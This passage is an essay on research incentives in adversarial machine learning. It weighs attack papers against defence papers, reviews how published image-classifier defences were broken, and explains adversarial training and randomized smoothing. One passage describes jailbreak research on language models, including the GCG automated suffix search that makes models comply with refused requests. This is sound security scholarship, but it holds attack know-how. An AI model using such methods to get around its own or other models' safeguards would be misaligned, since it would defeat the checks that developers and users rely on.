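Carlini puts Glaze in the same group. Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago, adds slight noise to artists' images that is meant to spoil any model trained on them. But someone can download the images, wait until a way to remove the noise is found, and then train on them. A later version of Glaze can't protect copies already downloaded. Carlini helped write a paper showing that removing the noise is not very hard. He and his coauthors sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but saw no reason to wait for a fix. Zhao criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini took the criticism to mean that he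 didn't care about improving security, and wrote the essay in reply. The essay gives only his side of the dispute.

Whether publishing the attack early helped artists depends on what they would have done without Glaze. Artists who posted images only because they trusted Glaze exposed more work each day they kept trusting it. Those who would have posted anyway lost little by using a tool that stopped some people from mimicking their style, and publishing the attack may have made things worse for them.

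Carlini's distinction also suggests that the standard for a defence should depend on what happens when it fails. A company can replace a filter on a model it runs itself, so a filter that stops half of all attacks could be worth having for a year. Glaze and any scheme for publishing encrypted training data have to withstand future attacks, because users can't take back what they have released.

Holding defences to a strict standard requires people who try to break them, and there may be very few such people. Carlini writes that he has coauthored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples "than the rest of the community combined". This is his own count, and he gives no figures. If it is even roughly right, he and his coauthors have done much of the testing for a literature of well over ten thousand papers. He also argues that no benchmark can replace an adaptive attack. Tests of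 defences may therefore be scarce even if attacks are plentiful.

Ordinary peer review doesn't make up for the shortage of tests. In *yet another broken defense* (2024), Carlini describes a defence with "impossible claims" that a leading security conference accepted, a year after the same thing had happened there. The designers sent him fixes, and he broke the defence for the third time by changing one line of code. This is one case, but it suggests that reviewers don't consistently hold defences to a near-perfect standard.

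### Ways to change the incentives

Zhang proposes no specific remedy and leaves the design of better incentives to future work. Other researchers have made proposals, but most of these address a broader or different problem.

One approach is to demand more of attack papers. Many of them claim to beat earlier attacks, which takes more evidence than showing that an attack exists. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that researchers often compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who know less. They re-examined one comparison in which the new attack used four substitute models and the older one, Square Attack, used none. Square Attack needed an average of 2,317 queries per image and the new attack 1,242. Suya and colleagues then tried adversarial examples made on the same substitute models first, and ran Square Attack only on the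 images for which these failed. This combination needed 117 queries and succeeded every time, whereas the new attack succeeded 97.7% of the time. The idea behind the combination had been published before the new attack.

They recommend comparing attacks that assume the same knowledge, letting each run until its success rate stops rising, and judging them by computing time instead of the number of steps. They also want tests on harder cases, such as smaller changes to the image and models trained to resist attack. Reviewers could adopt these rules without any new institution. The rules would discourage papers that claim an improvement over a weak rival, and would give defenders better attacks to test against. But they would not make defences easier to publish, and stronger attacks would break more of them.

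Eykholt and colleagues want attack papers to explain how an attacker would get the access that the attack assumes, and want defenders to be free to use protections outside the model, such as monitoring. An attacker who sends thousands of odd queries to a hospital's detector is conspicuous, so monitoring could stop the attack before it succeeds. But all 31 defences against adversarial examples in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for testing the security of models, either filter the inputs or change the model. Monitoring would give no early warning of many of the attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed, because the attacker uses only substitute models on their own computer and sends the target nothing until the final image.

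Monitoring is a partial defence, and some reviewers see no value in partial defences. SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on computer architecture, has published a blog post answering an imagined reviewer of this kind. The post argues that no system is secure and that most defence papers aim to make attacks harder, much as other papers aim to make computers faster. It also argues that simple attacks persist because advanced ones take a lot of engineering, but it makes an exception for advanced attacks that people can automate and use on a large class of systems. That exception matters a great deal in machine learning, where an attack is often a program that others can download and run. A partial defence should therefore get more credit if it forces attackers to do work that they can't automate.

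Credit for a defence depends on its designers saying exactly what it is supposed to stop. InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private, won second place in the Bell Labs Prize in 2020. Carlini complained that its designers called it private "without ever saying what that means", so nobody could write a paper that broke it. A modest claim is more useful than a sweeping one because other researchers can disprove it if it is wrong. For example, designers might claim that an attacker with 1,000 queries and no similar data will succeed less than 5% of the time.

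People who do break defences could also get more recognition. In the position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate track at each large conference for papers that show earlier work to be wrong or misleading. Their proposal covers all of machine learning, but one of their examples is a defence from an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper, which claimed that training on a small synthetic version of a data set protected privacy. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that the proof relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

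Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to a critique because they don't care about the paper it criticises, and sometimes hostile because they have ties to its authors. In the proposed track, reviewers would judge a critique by its rigour and by the influence of the work it criticises, and the original authors could respond. Critics can also be wrong, as when the researchers who tested the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. NeurIPS set a precedent for a special track when it created one for data sets and benchmarks, partly because researchers had too little incentive to produce them.

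NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in 2025 and is trying something narrower in 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, previously a separate venue, an official track of the conference. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper first, and the papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. They must concern work published since 2025, and may either confirm the original results or fail to reproduce them.

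Reproducing a defence's results may not test the defence, because someone who reruns the designers' own attacks on a defence that hides the gradient will get the same reassuring numbers. The call also invites work on whether claims hold more generally, which could include a new adaptive attack, but it doesn't explicitly invite one. The conference takes place in December 2026, so it is too early to know how many such papers the track will attract.

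Paying for independent tests would deal with the shortage more directly. Carlini mentions the bug bounties that companies pay for reports of flaws in their websites, but a newly proposed defence usually has no company behind it. A bounty also rewards only success. If nobody claims it, outsiders can't tell whether the defence is strong or nobody tried hard to break it. A funder could instead pay for, say, a month of attacks by a team that the designers didn't choose, and publish the result whatever it was.

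Funding for defence would help most where cost is the obstacle. Zhang suggests investing in secure hardware, deployment engineering and the upkeep of benchmarks, none of which fits easily into a conference paper. Grants for more defences against adversarial examples would be harder to justify unless they also paid for people to attack those defences.

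## When another attack paper adds little

The case for rewarding defence more is strongest where researchers already understand a threat well. Zhang says this of adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have mapped the threat.
2. Another attack paper on it would therefore teach them little.
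3. Another defence paper would protect people more.
4. People who now write attack papers could do good work on defence instead.
5. So the field should reward defence more, at least for this threat.

Zhang doesn't discuss whether attack researchers could do good work on defence, but if the number of researchers is fixed, the conclusion depends on their being able to. Any of the premises can be false even if the ones before it are true. For instance, researchers might understand a threat thoroughly and still not know how to improve the defences against it.

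### Defences that come too early

Zhang also presents the opposing view, that defences built before researchers understand how systems fail will be weak or misleading. For example, a defence that hides a model's probabilities and reports only a label would look sound to someone who didn't know that adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. Zhang accepts that defenders have needed earlier attack research, since even certified defences use it to define and test what they guarantee.

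As a field grows, the gap between the numbers of attack and defence papers can widen even if their ratio stays the same. Zhang's reply that the gap widened as the field matured therefore fails. The size of the gap is also irrelevant to whether early defences mislead people.

Some threats may still need mostly attack research, while others now need more good defences. Zhang also states this more moderate position, and it remains tenable. It is therefore important to know what researchers would learn from another attack paper, and how to tell when they understand a threat well.

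### What a new attack can teach

Large systems have so many flaws that finding another is rarely a surprise. In 2012, the computer security researchers David Basin and Srdjan Capkun cited an analysis of well-managed open-source projects that found 16,884 defects, or roughly one in every 2,200 lines of code. They argued that many attacks are worth reporting in the news but few are worth a research paper. An attacker can forge messages to any device that doesn't check who sent them, whether it is a car, a medical implant or a robot. Demonstrating this on one more device may persuade someone to withdraw it, but usually has little research value.

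Basin and Capkun value papers that present a new kind of attack, refine an existing one, or change what people assume attackers can do. They also want to know what caused the weakness and how much skill and money it takes to exploit. One of their examples is a protocol that Needham and Schroeder proposed in 1978 to let two parties confirm each other's identity, even if someone else could eavesdrop and forge messages. Eighteen years later, Lowe showed that a dishonest user of the protocol could defeat it by running two sessions at once and passing messages between them. After that, researchers took insiders much more seriously.

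Carlini made a similar distinction in his own work. In the early 2010s he found at least a hundred flaws in web applications and reported them, but he didn't publish most of them because there was little to learn from any one. He did publish a study of popular Chrome extensions, over half of which were vulnerable. The developers could fix the flaws he found, but the same class of mistake would keep appearing unless other people knew about it.

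Rando (2025) argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that many new attack papers on language models add little. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Rando compares jailbreak research to competing for the highest score on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, because many papers only show that a variation on a known method succeeds, say, 5% more often. He does not criticise early work like GCG in this way. GCG is an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a request. It was a new approach, and text found on one model often worked on others.

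*Do not write that jailbreak paper* says that researchers still test models with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors. That is some evidence that the successors taught them little, though researchers may also keep using an old attack to compare their results with earlier ones. The essay also mentions buffer overflows, an old type of software flaw, where researchers did better by looking for new kinds of attack or for defences.

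Basin and Capkun give more credit than Rando to refinements of known attacks. A reasonable way to judge a refinement is by whether it would change anyone's decision. A stronger membership inference attack, for example, might change the decision of a hospital that had relied on the older shadow-model test.

Some of Rando's colleagues objected that even minor jailbreak papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks people should work on more promising problems where they can. Newcomers could also learn by attacking new defences, which would be useful even with old methods.

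### How to recognise a mature threat

Zhang gives no test for whether researchers have mapped a threat. Four signs would be good evidence that they have, and anyone could check for them in the published papers.

The easiest sign to check is an unchanged threat model. If this year's attack papers assume the same goals, knowledge and access as those from five years ago, researchers have probably settled what the attacker can do. But they may instead have stopped questioning those assumptions, as the 18 years before Lowe's attack suggest. It therefore helps if someone has recently compared the assumptions with what real attackers do.

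Researchers should also agree on how to measure success, but for many threats they don't. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) treats defining success and limiting what attackers may do as challenges in their own right. For example, suppose an attack tries to reconstruct the private text "The cat is on the mat" and produces "The cat is on the hat". Only one letter is wrong, so the result would score as almost perfect on a measure based on spelling, but the meaning is different. Until researchers agree on whether that counts as a leak, they can't say whether one attack or defence is better than another.

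Few new attack papers on a well-studied threat should reveal a new kind of weakness. Software testers have a way to estimate how few. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) compares testing to a wildlife survey, in which each test is a sighting and each distinct program behaviour is a species. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of sightings. Suppose someone sorted 200 attack papers by the weakness they exploit, and six weaknesses appeared in only one paper each. The chance that the next paper would reveal a new weakness would be about 6/200, or 3%.

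*STADS* (2018) extends the idea to predict how much more a tester will find with a given amount of extra testing, which helps testers decide when to stop. Applying this to research papers would give only a rough answer. Researchers copy each other's topics and reviewers look for novelty, so papers are not random sightings. People would also disagree about which weaknesses count as different.

Discoveries can also become rare because everyone is searching in the same way. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes this problem in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. A sophisticated fuzzer may run millions of times until it seems to have found everything, and the next day a new five-line fuzzer finds many more bugs. A low rate of discovery is therefore better evidence of maturity if researchers have tried very different methods.

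The last sign is that old attacks, such as GCG for jailbreaks, are still the standard test. AutoAttack is similarly standard for adversarial examples, though it failed to expose the weakness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. A mature threat may therefore need hardly any new general-purpose attacks but still need a new attack for each serious defence.

### A model of the next paper

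A simple model can show how the value of another paper depends on existing research. The model is new and its numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate the value of research on any real threat.

Suppose there are a attack papers and d defence papers on a threat. Researchers know a share k of its weaknesses, and they have mitigated a share m of the ones they know:

k(a) = 1 − e^(−a/20)

m(d) = 1 − e^(−d/100)

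protection = k(a) × m(d)

Both shares rise fastest at the start. It takes about 14 attack papers to halve the share of weaknesses that nobody knows about, and about 69 defence papers to halve the share of known weaknesses that remain open, so defence papers are less productive by assumption. Multiplying k by m reflects the assumption that people can mitigate only weaknesses that someone has found.

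The slopes of these curves give the value of a little more work on either side:

gain from the next attack paper ≈ m(d) × e^(−a/20) / 20

gain from the next defence paper ≈ k(a) × e^(−d/100) / 100

The table gives protection and both gains at three points. The gains are in percentage points.

| Attack papers | Defence papers | Protection | Gain from next attack paper | Gain from next defence paper |
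|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 31.3% | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 40 | 7.3% | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.21 |

With 60 attack papers and 40 defence papers, researchers know 95% of the weaknesses and have mitigated 33% of those. The next defence paper adds about 7.8 times as much protection as the next attack paper, because few weaknesses are left to discover.

In the second row, a new kind of system has made most of the old knowledge irrelevant, so researchers know only as much as five attack papers would have taught them. The next attack paper now adds about 8.7 times as much as the next defence paper, assuming the old defences work as well on the new system as they did before. If the change also makes most of the defences ineffective, as in the last row, the next defence paper adds about 1.4 times as much as the next attack paper, because knowing about a weakness protects nobody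 if there is no way to mitigate it.

Having equal numbers of attack and defence papers does not in itself make the two equally valuable. With 40 defence papers, they are equally valuable at about 25 attack papers. With 60 attack papers, it takes about 157 defence papers.

Knowing which paper adds more isn't enough, because both may add little. Suppose defences are ten times harder, so that 100 becomes 1,000 in the formula for m. At 60 attack papers and 40 defence papers, the gain from the next defence paper then falls from 0.64 percentage points to 0.09. That is 9.4 times the gain from the next attack paper, a higher ratio than before, because weak defences also reduce the value of finding weaknesses. If every defence tried against a threat fails, the best decision may be to work on a different threat.

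### How quickly discoveries dry up

The model assumes that discoveries become rarer very quickly. Research on fuzzing supports the general idea of diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs and found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more new bug within 24 hours might take twice as many machines, and the next might take twice as many again.

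The curve may have a longer tail than the model's, particularly when people do the searching. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) gives the rate at which searchers find vulnerabilities as R = C/T^α, where T is the time spent searching. For a simple type of fuzzer, α was between 2 and 4, and for people who reported bugs to a company for rewards it was about 0.4. Under that formula, doubling the time spent cuts the fuzzer's rate by at least three quarters, but the people's by only about a quarter.

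Writing attack papers is probably more like the second kind of search. If the share of weaknesses still unknown is 1/(1 + a/20) instead of e^(−a/20), it falls equally fast at first but more slowly later. At 60 attack papers and 40 defence papers, researchers would then know only 75% of the weaknesses, and the next defence paper would add 4.9 times as much as the next attack paper, instead of 7.8 times. Defence papers would still add more, but the exact ratio depends on the shape of the curve for the threat in question.

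### Attacks as tests of defences

The model's most serious omission is that attacks test defences. It counts every published defence as one that works, so it cannot account for the value of a paper that breaks one.

Suppose that 13 of the 40 defences in the model don't work, and a new attack paper breaks all of them, much as Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen real ones. Recalculating with 27 defence papers lowers the estimated protection from 31% to 22%. Actual protection was already 22% before the attack paper, so the paper corrected an overestimate and did not reduce protection.

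A test like this can be far more useful than another defence. Suppose a hospital must choose one of ten published defences, two of which work, and can't tell which. It has a 20% chance of choosing one that works. An eleventh defence with the same 20% chance of working wouldn't change those odds, but a paper that breaks the eight bad defences would leave the hospital with only the two that work. Real tests are less decisive, since a defence that survives one may still fail the next.

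Even when a threat is mature, the field should not reward all attack papers less, because attacks on defences become more useful as the number of defences grows. Papers deserve less reward when they raise a success rate on a model everyone considers vulnerable, or apply a known method to a target that no one had reason to think would resist it. A reviewer can ask an author whether the attack tests a claim that someone relies on.

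Carlini wrote *yet another broken defense* partly to teach readers how to find the mistakes that the reviewers had missed. If more reviewers and defence designers could find such mistakes themselves, fewer broken defences would be published and the field would need fewer separate attack papers.

### Attackers, proofs and adoption

Some defences, such as differential privacy, don't depend on knowing the weaknesses first. The model would leave out their protection against undiscovered attacks, so it undervalues defence where protection can be proved.

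The model also leaves out how attackers respond. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats security as a race in which the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. If search times are exponentially distributed, a defender who takes four months on average to find a given flaw has a 75% chance of finding it before an attacker who takes a year on average. An attacker who expects to lose the race, or to be shut out soon after breaking in, may decide not to attack. Faster repair can therefore deter attacks without new research on either side.

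Finding more flaws can also help attackers before it helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, conclude from simple models of cyberattacks that growing investment on both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. As a simplified example, suppose each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, a share p × (1 − p) of the total. This share rises from 9% when p is 0.1 to 25% when p is 0.5, then falls back to 9% when p is 0.9. Better ways of finding flaws may therefore be most dangerous in the early stage, which is also when attack papers have the most value in the model.

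A defence also protects nobody until someone uses it. Zhang takes seriously the objection that the field needs to get better at turning existing defences into working products, because many of them slow a system down, make it less accurate or require changes to hardware. If only 10% of the systems in the model use the available defences, raising that to 20% would double the protection people get. Doubling it without more adoption would take about 68 more defence papers. Zhang replies that private engineering alone doesn't build shared knowledge of what works. That is a good reason to publish defences, but engineers who put existing defences to use might still protect more people than researchers who write new ones.

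### Exaggerated threats

Attack research can also show that a threat is weaker than people feared. In *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from the updates that participants send to a server in federated learning. The server starts with random noise as its guess at a participant's data, computes the update that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the one it received.

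Many papers on this attack assume that the participant puts all their data in one batch and updates the model once. Real participants usually make many updates before sending anything, so the server receives only the total change, which combines steps calculated on successive versions of the model.

Du and colleagues measured how different the reconstructed images looked from the originals, and considered any image scoring above 0.1 unrecognisable. In one test where the participant had four small photographs, a leading attack scored 0.019 after one update, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. After four updates, both attacks they tried scored above 0.1 on both image collections. Participants with thousands of photographs would normally make far more updates than that.

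The attack also worked much better early in training. For one of the nine models followed over 100 rounds, reconstructions revealed nothing useful after about 15 rounds. Even when the attack recovered the outline of a clock, it didn't recover the time shown. Images were also harder to recover when they were larger or when there were more of them.

The attacks failed against a simple defence, storing each number in participants' updates with only two bits, which reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5% in one experiment. Limiting the size of the updates, another common defence, had almost no effect on the attacks. Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is fragile and easy to defend against in practice. But for some of their results, they treat a loss of up to 30% in accuracy as acceptable, which few hospitals would agree to.

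Their conclusion needs the same scrutiny as any other claim about a defence. They included an attack designed to get past altered updates, which makes the result more convincing. They studied images and a server that follows the rules while trying to learn what it can. It remains uncertain whether the conclusion holds for text, or for a server that tampers with the model to make participants' updates more revealing.

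*Hear No Evil* (2025) deals with servers that tamper with the model. It proposes that participants check the model's parameters for suspicious statistical patterns before they train it, and argues that with such checks these attacks are no serious threat to practical systems either. The designers assessed their own defence, so the claim would be more convincing if the defence withstood an adaptive attack by someone else.

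These papers are a good argument for testing known attacks in realistic conditions, but a much weaker one for publishing another attack tested in easy conditions, because papers like that created the exaggerated fear. Zhang's count excludes surveys, so it wouldn't include Du and colleagues' paper as an attack paper. A field could publish far fewer new attacks tested in easy conditions and still do plenty of work to correct mistaken estimates of risk.

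### Moving people to defence

Attack researchers may not be good at building defences, as Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) warn in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*. They ran three contests with 156 teams in total. Most teams came from an online security course whose students averaged ten years of programming experience. Teams wrote software that had to be secure, tried to break one another's programs, and then fixed the flaws that others had found.

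In the contests, teams that had successfully built a program found more security bugs than those that hadn't. Building experience may have taught them where mistakes are likely, or they may have been better programmers. Either way, the result shows that builders can be good at breaking, but not whether people who specialise in breaking can build well. The contests also used ordinary software, where a programmer can draw on reliable cryptographic tools, while someone designing a robust image classifier has much less to start from.

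*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their previous research, according to a 2025 evaluation of the study. The evaluator praises the data but suggests other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. Moving from membership inference attacks to defences against them is also a short move, since the researcher already knows the models, the data and the ways defences fail.

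Specialised attack skills may not stay useful for long. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Ablon and Bogart's finding that people who look for software vulnerabilities stay relevant for about three years on average. If attack researchers in machine learning have to learn new techniques at a similar rate, moving to defence would take less extra effort, because they would have had to do some retraining anyway.

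By the model's rough estimate, when there are 60 attack papers and 40 defence papers, a researcher who gives up one attack paper needs to produce only about 0.13 of a defence paper in the same time for the switch to be worthwhile. The switch is therefore worthwhile if a good defence takes five times as long as an attack, but not if it takes ten times as long. The threshold would be higher for researchers who are good at breaking defences, because the model leaves out the value of that work.

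Carlini says he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, and that people get far more done on important work that interests them than on work they have to force themselves to do. Better rewards for defence would probably most influence students who haven't yet chosen a speciality. Experienced attackers could contribute to defence without changing speciality, by testing what those students build.

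## Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the oldest of the three threats, and research on them has most of the signs of maturity. In 2018, designers of image defences usually assumed that an attacker knew everything about the model and could change every pixel slightly. The main public ranking of defences is still based on the same assumption in 2026, and researchers agree on how to measure success.

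### The standard problem

A digital colour photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. In the standard problem, the attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. With the numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a model f is robust on a photograph x with true label y if

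f(x′) = y for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for all i,

where i runs over all the numbers in the photograph. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test photographs on which it is robust.

Nobody can try every permitted x′, so researchers run an attack and count the model's errors. If the model gets 40 of 100 photographs wrong under attack, its robust accuracy on them is at most 60%. A better attack may lower that upper bound, and a proof that the model classifies 35 of the photographs correctly for every permitted x′ would show that its robust accuracy is at least 35%. Since everyone uses the same photographs and the same limit, other people can check whether a new defence or attack has changed the measured accuracy.

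Carlini and colleagues call a threat model that allows only tiny changes "highly limited". The author of a malicious program, for example, can make large changes as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues defend the problem as a useful exercise, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. But a model with perfect robust accuracy could still be easy to fool with a sticker.

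### Defences that failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They left out two others that came with proofs and one that claimed to work only against attackers who couldn't see the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the gradient from attackers. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

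One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to alter the pixel. Athalye and his coauthors ran each image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. This approximation was good enough to find adversarial examples.

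Another defence randomly resized each image and added a random border, so a gradient calculated for one size and border was of little use against the next. Its designers said that an attack covering a large number of these random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at every step of their attack, which reduced the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

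Designers then started to test their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen defences they examined, using existing techniques. The designers had often tested with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

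The table shows five of the failures, all for changes of about 8/255. Three of these defences included adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), and Mixup Inference used a variant of it.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
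| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net | Deletes pixels at random and fills them in | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

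Some of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples. One added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the noise changed the model's scores in a suspicious way. Its designers reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until the model gave both images similar scores. After they also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of their adversarial examples, although it still rejected some unaltered images.

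Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence published at the time would have failed. But they chose them before they knew the outcomes, and in all but one case the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked. The nine defences from 2018 are better evidence of how often defences failed, because they were all the defences at that conference that were claimed, without a proof, to resist an attacker with full knowledge.

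### What the tests taught

By 2018, an attacker could already reduce the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 model to zero. Attacks on defended models then showed that adding a defence can make a model weaker. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, adversarial training gave an accuracy of about 50% alone, but only 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. Adding ME-Net to adversarial training reduced accuracy from over 40% to 32%. In each case, the designers had trained the model on adversarial examples from an attack that worked badly against their own defence, so the model remained vulnerable to stronger attacks.

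Athalye and colleagues advise designers to be suspicious if a one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. An attack with no limit on the size of the changes should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. If it fails, the attack is faulty. An attacker who can't see the model also shouldn't do better than one who can. Yet the designers of thermometer encoding published results in which their direct attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model reduced it to 67%.

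In their evaluation rules, Carlini and colleagues ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running well-known attacks with their usual settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those settings on other defences. Anything designers keep secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the model. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

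Ordinary testing can't replace an attack, because random tests are likely to miss rare failures, while an attacker searches for them directly. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has withstood these tests better than any other defence without a proof. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss ℓ as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that do best when an attacker has first made each image as hard as possible:

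minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker's part comes first. Starting from a random point within the limit, the training program repeats the step

x′ ← clip(x′ + α × sign(∇ℓ)),

which moves each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The clip operation pulls back any value that has gone beyond ε. After several steps, the program updates the model to classify the altered image correctly, then moves on to new images and attacks the updated model.

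Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed this version, one of the two defences from 2018 that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 47%, which was consistent with its designers' claims. The other defence was a variant whose designers made much weaker claims.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten attack steps per image multiplies the total by about eleven. Robust models also tend to require larger networks and more data.

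*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and does not transfer from one threat model to another. For example, a model trained against changes of 8/255 per pixel may do badly if the attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the model gives the most common answer with probability pA and the next most common with probability pB. Then no change smaller than

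R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. A shift of length r is r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, it lowers pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both probabilities to 50%. Any smaller shift leaves the original answer ahead, however cleverly the attacker chose it. (In practice, the defender estimates pA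 and pB from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.)

A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is well outside the radius. If every number changes by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 2.9/255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it holds only up to about 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest change a digital image can store. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the guaranteed radius is typically smaller than changes people can't see.

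More noise increases the radius only if the model can still recognise the image. If σ rises to 1, but pA falls to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.52. The defender also has to run the model many times for each image.

Akhtar and colleagues mention a "Shadow Attack" that another team designed to break certified defences. If the defence's proof is correct, such an attack has to go outside the threat model, for example by making a change that exceeds the certified radius but still looks natural.

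### Slower gains

RobustBench is a public ranking of defences on the standard problem. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks in case a defence has become tuned too closely to the fixed set.

In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, which dates from 2024, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so an attacker could still make it mislabel more than a quarter of the photographs. An earlier copy of the ranking on Carlini's website has a 2023 model in first place with 71.07%, and RobustBench's software guide uses a 2019 model with 59.53% as an example. Robust accuracy rose by about 2.9 percentage points a year between the 2019 and 2023 models, then by 2.6 points in 2024. The ranking shows no improvement after that.

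The leading model labels 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Athalye and colleagues' undefended model reached 95% in 2018, and newer undefended models do better, so defence now reduces ordinary accuracy only modestly on this collection. However, it requires large amounts of data and computation. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10 itself. A 2023 model that scored 70.69% under attack used 50 million synthetic images and a smaller network, so six times as many synthetic images and a larger network raised accuracy under attack by about three points.

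Progress seems to have stopped even earlier on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench's leading model on that dataset dates from 2023 and has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

The runner-up on both lists, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the leading model. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the addition. The same happened on CIFAR-100. Even with a standard attack and a public ranking, someone had to attack this defence specifically to find out that it hadn't helped.

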